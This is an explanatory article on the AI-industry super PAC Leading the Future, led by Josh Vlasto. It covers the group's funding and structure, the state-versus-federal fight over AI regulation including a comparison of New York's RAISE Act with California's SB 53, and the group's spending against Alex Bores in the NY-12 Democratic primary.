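# Josh Vlasto and the Leading the Future super PAC's campaign against state AI regulation

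## Josh Vlasto and how Leading the Future was set up

Josh Vlasto is a Democratic political strategist. Since August 2025, he and a Republican counterpart, Zac Moffatt, have run Leading the Future, a super PAC that investors and executives in the artificial intelligence industry fund to influence elections. The group wants Congress to pass a single set of national AI rules in place of the differing laws that states have begun to pass. It backs candidates of both parties who share that aim and campaigns against some who do not. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety law and was running for Congress.

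### The two strategists

Vlasto worked in New York politics as press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo. He is a partner in the communications firm Bamberger & Vlasto. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025), published the day after Leading the Future's launch, noted that he has been a spokesman since 2023 for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political spending group. He kept that job when he joined Leading the Future, and Molly White, a researcher who tracks both industries' political money, describes him as working for both networks at once.

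Vlasto's work for Fairshake suggests how he selects allies. A columnist at Fortune (2024) asked him whether a pro-crypto candidate could do or say anything that would end the group's support. Vlasto replied by email that Fairshake would back "those who want to keep Web3 innovation and jobs in America", Web3 being the industry's name for internet services built on blockchains. He named no conduct that would rule a candidate out. Leading the Future uses the same single-issue test, with AI in place of crypto.

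Moffatt founded the digital campaign firm Targeted Victory in 2009 and had been digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. According to the launch press release, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), published by the business news site Georgia CEO, his firm has raised over $2 billion online for its clients and has worked for more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* names Targeted Victory as a key player in the crypto industry's earlier campaign to win over Washington.

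American campaign consultants mostly work for one party, and a Republican candidate's staff has little reason to trust a former Schumer aide. The pairing gives the group someone each side knows. It also follows from the group's goal of a national AI law, which will almost certainly need support from both parties because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. In May 2026, when the group endorsed three Democrats, Vlasto told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it was building "a broad coalition of policymakers". The donors are less evenly balanced than the leadership. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two of the largest donors, both gave millions to a super PAC for Donald Trump in 2024.

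### Super PACs and preemption

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give them money or coordinate with their campaigns. Its advertisements are therefore independent expenditures, which it plans and pays for on its own. It reports this spending and the names of its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Corporations and very wealthy individuals have become a major source of such spending since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*.

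Nonprofit advocacy groups, often called 501(c)(4)s after a section of the US tax code, work under looser rules. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, explains that such a group can run an advertisement criticising a named candidate's record on AI. As long as the text avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to give the government an annual statement of its total income. It does not have to name its donors, and critics call this kind of funding dark money.

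All this money supports preemption, in which a federal law can displace state laws on the same subject. How much it displaces depends on the text. A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Congress can also forbid state rules without supplying any of its own. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed something close to that, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, inside a large budget bill. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had been supportive of the moratorium. The Senate removed it after members of both parties objected. Leading the Future launched on August 25, 2025, within months of that defeat, and another attempt in Congress failed before the year ended.

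### The network part by part

The main committee, Leading the Future, takes in the large donations and passes money on. In its filings through March 2026, it reported no independent expenditures.

Two other super PACs buy the advertisements, Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. The main committee sent each of them $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026. It then gave each $10 million more between April and June, bringing the pair's total to $40 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Because of the split, a Democratic primary voter who looks up the sponsor of an advertisement finds a committee that supports Democrats.

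Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, pays for policy advertising. When Vlasto and Moffatt announced it in October 2025, they told Axios that they would "expose and challenge the misinformation" of ideological groups (*AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). A month later the nonprofit's director, Nathan Leamer, launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy (CNBC, *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy*, 2025).

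All three super PACs disclose their donors, but the nonprofit Build American AI does not. Its money cannot have come mainly from Leading the Future, at least in 2025. NOTUS wrote that Leading the Future gave $5 million each to Build American AI and the two party committees, but Leading the Future's filing for that year leaves at most $500,000 for recipients other than political committees and its own suppliers. The donors who paid for the $10 million campaign probably gave directly to the nonprofit, without public disclosure.

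The network has grown to include American Mission Florida, a state-level committee that received $3 million from the main committee in March 2026, and a fourth federal super PAC, Building the Future, which began advertising in October 2026 in support of data centers.

### The Fairshake method

Leading the Future copied its plan from Fairshake, and the copying is no secret. The method has five steps.

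The first is to raise far more money than any single race needs, as Fairshake did when it raised over $200 million for the 2024 elections. The group then announces the total. A super PAC with $100 million in the bank interests every member of Congress, including the great majority it will never mention in an advertisement. Leading the Future announced its figure on its first day but didn't file its first full accounts with the FEC until January 30, 2026, so for five months politicians had only the group's own number to go by.

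The next step is to punish opponents visibly. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California, and smaller sums against Representatives Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush. The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics* noted that none of the advertisements against these three mentioned blockchain technology. Such an attack can use any subject that turns voters against the candidate, and does not need to persuade them about the industry's issue.

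The fourth step is to reward friends in both parties, which keeps the industry from becoming one party's enemy. Fairshake had a sister committee for each party, and Think Big and American Mission follow the same design. Other politicians then draw the lesson for themselves. A person familiar with Fairshake told *The New Yorker*, "if you are anti we will tear you apart", as quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror*.

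The 2024 results set a striking precedent. Porter lost. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, also lost after Fairshake bought $12 million of advertising for his Republican opponent. The next Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency, and CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) credits the law to the industry's election spending.

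It is harder to tell how much of this Fairshake caused. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* found that the pro-Israel group AIPAC also spent money in all 29 races the main Fairshake committee entered, about $32 million to Fairshake's $41 million. Some people in the crypto industry privately wondered whether Fairshake had picked those races to share in AIPAC's wins. Even if Fairshake's spending did not decide the races, the method can still work, because its last step depends on what politicians believe about the money.

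It can also drive off allies. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and major Democratic donor, had given Fairshake $500,000 but broke with it in August 2024 over its ads against Brown, which appeared just before he was due to meet Schumer about crypto legislation. A year later, Conway was among the founding backers of Leading the Future. He gave $500,000 to Think Big, its Democratic committee.

The main strategic question about the group is whether a plan made for crypto suits AI. Few voters in 2024 had strong views on crypto, so Fairshake met little resistance on the issue. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead the rival network Public First, told NOTUS that AI is different because it is a technology "that everyone has a view on", and that money would not be enough to win over the public. The distinction is real, though Carson has an obvious interest in drawing it.

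### The donors and the totals

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, which the firm attributed equally to Andreessen and Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, but OpenAI itself gave nothing. The only AI company listed is the search firm Perplexity, which gave $100,000, although the launch press release called the group "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators".

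In February 2026 Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million, the only donation in Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter. Apart from Conway's gift to Think Big, the party committees' only other notable outside donation was $250,000 to American Mission from the firm of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. These donations total about $75.9 million, and Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans account for nearly 99% of it.

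News outlets have reported much larger figures. These differ because some come from the group's announcements and others from FEC filings, and because they cover different parts of the network.

| Date | Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over $100 million | launch press release | money "committed" to the group |
| End of 2025 | $125 million | the group's statement | super PACs and nonprofits together |
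| End of 2025 | $50.3 million | FEC filing | main committee only, with interest |
| End of March 2026 | $75.5 million | FEC filings | main committee only, with interest |
| April 2026 | over $140 million | the group's statement | main committee and all affiliates |
| June 2026 | over $75 million | NPR | main committee; matches the FEC filings |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports the April announcement, and *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story that Michigan Public carried, gives the June figure.

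Part of the gap is money in the nonprofit, which no FEC filing covers, and part is probably money that had been promised but not yet received. On launch day, when the group announced more than $100 million, the main committee had received $25.1 million. At the end of 2025 the network claimed to have raised $125 million and to hold $70 million in cash, which would mean it had spent some $55 million in under five months. But its super PACs had spent less than $2 million by then, and the nonprofit's one large campaign had a budget of $10 million. By April the announced total had risen by only about $15 million, although a single gift from Andreessen Horowitz in February was worth $25 million. The simplest explanation is that the group had already counted at least some of that gift in its 2025 total.

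Little new money came in afterwards. The main committee had $51.1 million at the end of March, transferred $20 million over the next three months and finished June with $31.5 million. In December 2026, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's spending tracker, still put donations to the committee at $75.1 million. The tracker's total for the whole network, $80.8 million, seems to count one $5 million transfer to Think Big twice.

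The Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance law, objects more to the concentration of the money than to its amount. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it argues that a very small group with a financial stake in the rules is drowning out everyone else who will live under them. It makes the same complaint about Anthropic, the AI company on the opposing side. Vlasto and Moffatt present their group as a response to pressure that already existed. At the launch, they spoke of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and called their network the counterforce.

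### Public First

Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, soon responded to Leading the Future by founding Public First, according to the encyclopedia entry reproduced on Kris Yotam's wiki. Public First backs candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards, and it opposes preemption unless Congress first passes serious protections. Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could properly displace state ones.

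The two networks are structured similarly. Public First has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: one bipartisan, one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and one for Republicans (Defending Our Values). In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments settled AI policy. A Public First spokesman told CNBC that the nonprofit may use the gift only to educate the public about AI policy, not for political purposes.

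That restriction limits how Anthropic's own money can be spent, but it does little to limit the rest of the network. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, which leaves about $60 million from other donors, most of them unnamed. Every dollar Anthropic gives for public education frees a dollar of theirs for elections. Between April and June, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, whose filings list Public First Action as the source but not its donors. Anthropic's staff have also given directly to the bipartisan super PAC, without that restriction, including $1 million from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading the Future has therefore been more open about election money than Public First Action's network, because its largest known donors gave directly to a super PAC under their own names.

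## The case against state AI laws, tested on New York's RAISE Act

Leading the Future argues that differing state AI laws raise companies' costs and slow the development of new products. It says this slowdown means fewer American jobs and helps China take the lead, so Congress should set a single national framework.

Vlasto has made each step of the argument in public. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch in August 2025, he and Moffatt accused their opponents of trying to "erect a patchwork of regulation" and to keep American workers from sharing in the gains of US leadership. That November, they applied the argument to New York in a joint statement against Bores, which appears in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot*, a copy of a CNBC report. The statement called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws"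 that would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. In July 2026, Vlasto told CNBC that he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" and that it was urgent because companies and the public were adopting AI so quickly.

Supporters of preemption often support the claim about costs by counting state laws, though a count does not show how many of them bind the same company on the same subject, which is what would raise its costs. A column in Townhall (2025), for example, noted that all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2024 and that more than 75 became law. Colorado offers better evidence. In 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, and its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, warned that the law would "create a complex compliance regime". Polis asked Congress to preempt such laws, according to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. The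 legislature delayed the law and then, as Fortune (2026) reported, weakened it.

The effect of these costs on jobs and competition with China is harder to check. It depends on whether the costs are large enough to change what companies build, and on which companies bear them. The RAISE Act is a useful test of both because Vlasto and Moffatt chose it as their example and California has a very similar law.

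Vlasto accepts some regulation of AI. The November statement describes a national framework that "protects users", and CNBC found that Leading the Future and Public First both accept some safeguards and overlap on protecting children online. Vlasto also told CNBC that Leading the Future supports the signed version of the RAISE Act, which mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon.

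### The act as passed, the act as signed and California's SB 53

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December 19. She objected in a message that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened negotiations with a near copy of SB 53, which California had enacted that September. Bores and his co-sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, then won back some stricter terms. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year, and the legislature had amended the RAISE Act by April 2026.

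The table below compares the RAISE Act as passed, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025); the act as signed, from the Senate's amendment *S. 8828*; and the California law, from AGORA's copy, *California SB 53* (2025).

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the act as signed |
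| What they must publish | A safety and security protocol, including testing procedures | A framework describing "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model | The same documents, without the words "in detail" |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
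| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |

The amendment cut the penalties by 90%, but the loss of the ban on dangerous releases probably matters more. The act as passed defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention and committing what would be a crime. If a release created an unreasonable risk of such harm, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it. The act as signed requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, which they write themselves. Gluck (2025), in *Comparison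 of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, noted that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, originally contained the same kind of ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of an incident. The act as passed gave a developer 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The act as signed counts unauthorized access to the weights as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a theft by a foreign government would not count if nobody was hurt. The signed text is broader in its definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at just over 50 casualties and includes a model that evades its developer's control.

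### What a developer must do twice

A company with more than $500 million in revenue that offers a frontier model in both New York and California can write one safety framework for both states, because the two laws list the same ten topics. New York requires the company to describe in detail how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one, so a framework written for New York should satisfy California too. The company can also publish one report on each new model, because both laws require the same contents and accept a system card, the technical description that many developers already publish.

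The company does have to send its confidential reports twice. It must summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months, and send the summary to both California's Office of Emergency Services and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. It must also report incidents to both offices. The two laws define an incident in the same words, so a company that reports to both within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. If it fails to report, both states can fine it.

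Each state adds its own duties. New York requires a large developer to file a statement of its ownership, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. California protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Neither state forbids anything that the other requires, so some duties overlap and others add to the total, but none conflict. Gluck's 2026 edition of the comparison describes the required frameworks and public disclosures as identical.

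This gives little support to the claim that the RAISE Act would slow American innovation. The act adds a second set of filings, New York's fees and some legal work, and most of that burden falls on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and report incidents, but only large developers face penalties if they don't.

The argument about China fits the amended act even less well. City & State pointed out that the original test, spending on computing power, would have covered Chinese developers with little revenue. The amended act's revenue test leaves some of them out, although it counts affiliates' revenue and so would still cover a laboratory owned by a large company. Leading the Future therefore attacked a version that would have covered more of America's foreign rivals than the one it supports.

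The group has a better argument about future rules. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and California must review its definitions every year, so the two laws could diverge. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier models, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Fortune reported that Connecticut, Washington and Utah now require developers to embed data in digital content to show whether AI created or altered it. A company can meet two near-identical laws with one set of documents, but this becomes harder as more states write different laws.

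California and New York each allow their regulator to designate a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer that meets the federal standard then satisfies the state rule. California has also used preemption itself, through SB 53, which overrides any rules the state's cities and counties have made since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

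### Opposition in 2025, support in 2026

In November 2025 Vlasto and Moffatt said that "bills like the RAISE Act" threatened American competitiveness and undermined national security. Eight months later, Vlasto denied that the group opposed state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act. The act had changed in between, but how much that explains the difference between the two statements is open to dispute.

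The change may reflect a consistent preference for rules that match across states. CNBC attributed the group's support to Hochul's amendments, which brought New York's law closer to California's. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the signed act for the same reason, calling it "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". According to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the signed version, even though money connected with the two companies funds opposing political networks. Leading the Future had not ruled out state action, and in its launch press release, published by Georgia CEO, it promised to advance a policy agenda "at the federal and state levels".

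The group's support for the act could also be seen as a retreat. In November it had called for one national framework, and the act is a second state law, even if it closely follows the first. New York still has a shorter reporting deadline than California, higher fines for repeat violations and a regulator that can write new rules. The sponsors present such differences as a victory over the industry in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, and Bores told City & State that they proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". By July 2026 the act was law and Bores had lost his primary, so the group gave up little by supporting it.

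The legal texts partly support the claim of consistency, because the amendment removed the largest fines and the ban on dangerous releases, neither of which was in California's SB 53. But the objections in the November statement would also apply to SB 53 and the signed act. The group seems to have settled for state laws modelled on California's until Congress acts. That position is coherent, but milder than the one it took when it was attacking Bores.

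### Objections and replies

When Vlasto and Moffatt began their campaign, Congress had no law ready to replace state AI laws. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who helps lead his party's House commission on AI, told CNBC that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". Supporters of preemption cite precedents. Thierer points to aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety, where Congress has overridden state rules. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation*, written after the 2025 moratorium failed, compares AI to aviation safety and nuclear research. But in aviation and drug safety, a federal agency writes and enforces detailed rules. The comparison therefore supports the kind of national framework Vlasto says he wants, but not blocking state laws before such a framework exists.

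A further objection is that states can try out rules before Congress adopts them. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the California and New York laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". The main House proposal of June 2026 borrows California's revenue threshold and its casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk. The reply is that one state's AI rules rarely affect only that state. A developer that sells the same model everywhere may build it to suit the strictest state, whose legislature then makes policy for people who never elected it. Both sides can cite Colorado, where the legislature passed a law that the governor thought unworkable and then corrected it without help from Congress.

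### Preemption in Washington

Vlasto's remedy depends on Congress, which had not passed it by December 2026. After the Senate removed the moratorium from the 2025 budget bill and a second attempt failed, President Trump issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House was a natural ally for Leading the Future. Fortune reported at the group's launch that its policy would mostly match that of Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks. But administration officials were frustrated with the group over its ties to Democratic operatives, according to an NBC report cited in Newsio's copy.

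An executive order does not itself repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of EPIC, which has contested every federal move toward preemption since that December. If EPIC is right, Leading the Future has to use its money to win votes in Congress.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them. The draft would impose a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

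Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft contains federal rules. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, the most the RAISE Act as passed allowed for a repeat offence. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call found no distinction in the draft between federalizing a law and preempting it.

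The Obernolte-Trahan draft offers much of what Vlasto asks for, and it also shows how demanding Public First's position is. Brad Carson, who co-leads the Public First network, accepts preemption by a comprehensive federal law, but he called preemption under this draft a "generational mistake". He objected that it would turn the present minimum into a federal ceiling and prevent states from dealing with new harms. The draft's audits, incident reports and heavy fines evidently did not make it comprehensive enough for him. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thinks the draft fails that test because states have done far more for child safety and consumer protection.

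If courts read the word "development" narrowly, most child safety and consumer laws would survive and Steinhauser's objection would be much weaker. But a state law on what a chatbot may tell a child, which governs the use of AI, may require a company to retrain its model, so a developer could argue that the law also regulates development. Safety groups expect the preemption clause to block more state laws in practice than its sponsors suggest.

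By August, Obernolte and Trahan had also proposed the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of advanced models. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed that developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute over preemption could "derail legislation that is otherwise needed". Vlasto's main demand, preemption, may therefore delay the national rules he says are urgent, although Carson's resistance to it adds to the deadlock.

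The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. Its form may well change, because Republicans will no longer control the House agenda. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, had told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Lieu pointed out that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal privacy standard that works as a floor. An AI law on that model would let states set stricter rules, so it would not give Vlasto the single set of rules he wants. Any bill will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, before the new Congress meets.

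## The campaign against Alex Bores in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores has represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the New York State Assembly since January 2023. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked from 2014 to 2019 for Palantir, which sells data software to government agencies and companies. He was the RAISE Act's lead sponsor in the Assembly. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary in NY-12, where Jerry Nadler was retiring after more than three decades in Congress.

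The district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per head in the country, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story. Its voters are so heavily Democratic that whoever won the Democratic primary was nearly certain to win the seat. Bores's main rivals were Micah Lasher, an Upper West Side assemblyman who had worked for Nadler, Michael Bloomberg and Governor Hochul; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; and George Conway, a former Republican lawyer known for his attacks on Donald Trump.

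### The first target

Vlasto and Moffatt announced on November 17, 2025 that Bores would be their first target. According to Newsio's copy of the CNBC report, their statement accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation". Bores cited his degree, his two patents and his years in the technology industry, and said that people who feared regulators with such knowledge were "telling on themselves". Later that morning he used the attack to ask for donations on X. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) quotes him thanking the super PAC, in an interview with WIRED, for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation.

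Bores's campaign raised $2.24 million in one quarter, twice as much as Schlossberg's and more than three times as much as Lasher's, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Fundraising in New York's 12th Congressional District*. Some of his donors worked for companies on either side of the dispute. By early June, Anthropic employees had given him $186,000 and OpenAI employees $57,500, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, even though OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks. His campaign bought no advertising of its own until May 11, according to AIChief's summary of an article in The Verge.

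### The advertisements

Think Big, the network's Democratic committee, ran the advertising against Bores. Its first ad, in December 2025, cost nearly $120,000 to air. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reported that the ad attacked his support for AI regulation. WYSU quotes an early ad, almost certainly the same one, as warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

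Think Big spent $326,000 to run the January 2026 immigration ad on television and online. The ad accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir by building and selling technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Wright, a CNN reporter, described a similar ad, possibly the same one, in which the narrator says "ICE is powered by Bores' tech". Before any of the ads appeared, Bores predicted that they would have little to do with his policies, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico Magazine article.

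Immigration was a shrewd choice of subject because federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the Democrats in the race, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE. Think Big kept spending through the winter. It had paid $1.1 million for television ads and messages by February 19, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), and it made three more payments worth $317,000 on March 2.

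By June the attacks had shifted to Bores's own backers. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five ads in one commercial break during a televised debate were about him. Think Big's ad claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him, presumably a reference to the money from donors linked to Anthropic. The other two supported him, and one used a robotic voice as the character of an AI super PAC built to destroy him. On June 15 Think Big spent another $70,738 on mailers.

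Bores's opponents made a similar charge. Schlossberg told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Fortune (2026). Bores replied that the race had begun with AI donors pledging $10 million to stop him because he had passed a strong safety law.

Of the ads that reporters described in any detail, only the December one argued against the RAISE Act. The others followed Fairshake's method of attacking a candidate on whatever subject would hurt most. FEC reports list the price and medium of each purchase but not its message, so they don't show how much Think Big spent on ads about AI policy and how much on ads about ICE.

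### The dispute over Palantir

Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and the television stations, calling the January ad "false and defamatory". Palantir held a contract with ICE while Bores worked there, but he says he never worked on it and that he declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. His campaign said that software in a 2018 patent bearing his name had helped the Justice Department read banks' loan records and was not part of the company's work for ICE. Bores says he left Palantir because of ICE, although City & State noted that the controversy had begun well before his departure.

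Vlasto answered the letter by accusing Bores of hypocrisy. He said Bores had spent years "inside the very systems he attacks" and should disclose his pay, the products he had worked on and whether Palantir had used them in its work for ICE. But the ad had already stated as fact that Bores built technology for ICE, so Vlasto's demand suggests that the group had no direct evidence for this. Briefly's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* reports that five current and former Palantir employees told Fast Company they considered the campaign opportunistic, and some thought it misrepresented his record. The group could fairly point out that Bores had spent five years at a company that served ICE, but its claim about his own work went further than the evidence Vlasto offered.

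The ad also drew attention to one of the network's donors, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. When City & State asked about him, Vlasto said Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican committee, not to Think Big. That was true, but Leading the Future funds both committees.

### The money on each side

Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, almost half of it after June 4, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Bores said on election night that his opponents had spent over $10 million, more than the filings show. Four super PACs spent more than twice Think Big's total to support him.

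| Committee | Main backers | Spending for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First Action | about $13.1 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | individual donors, including an Anthropic researcher who gave $290,000 | $1.8 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | mainly unions and technology workers | $0.3 million |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two rival networks spent $21.3 million on the race. Subtracting Think Big's spending from that total gives the figure for Jobs and Democracy. WYSU gives the figure for Larsen's committee, and the Campaign Finance Dashboard gives Dream NYC's spending and donors. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance bought its first ads only five days before the vote, although it had already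 raised $5 million.

News outlets published different totals for the support because they counted different committees. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives $13 million, which covers only the Public First network. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* cites a Politico tally of $18 million, which adds Larsen's committee and, it seems, Dream NYC. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) gives $19.4 million for the same three committees. The extra $1.4 million or so may come from duplicate filings, since Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists a $294,142 Jobs and Democracy purchase six times in three days.

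Most of this support came late. Jobs and Democracy entered the race in February with $450,000 and had spent $3.9 million by June 9, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). That leaves about $9 million for the last two weeks, when the group bought television time, digital ads, newspaper pages and a billboard on a truck. Some of the online support for Bores came from undisclosed sources. Nguyen writes that Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts promoting him, along with evidence linking them to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment.

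A super PAC supported by Bloomberg spent $10 million to promote Lasher. If Think Big's attacks on Bores count as help for Lasher, each of the two leading candidates benefited from a little over $18 million of outside spending.

### The result and what followed

Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg took 11%, the public health expert Nina Schwalbe 7% and Conway 6%. Lasher led by 40,106 votes to 35,822 in an unofficial count late that night, according to Saltonstall and Seltz (2026), in *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race*.

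The outcome did little for Leading the Future's policy aims. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. He then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

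Think Big had spent nothing against Lasher, so support for the RAISE Act cannot have been its only reason for targeting Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future spent the money partly to warn other politicians that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Vlasto has played down the choice, saying that Bores "just happened to be first", according to AI CERTs, a certification company.

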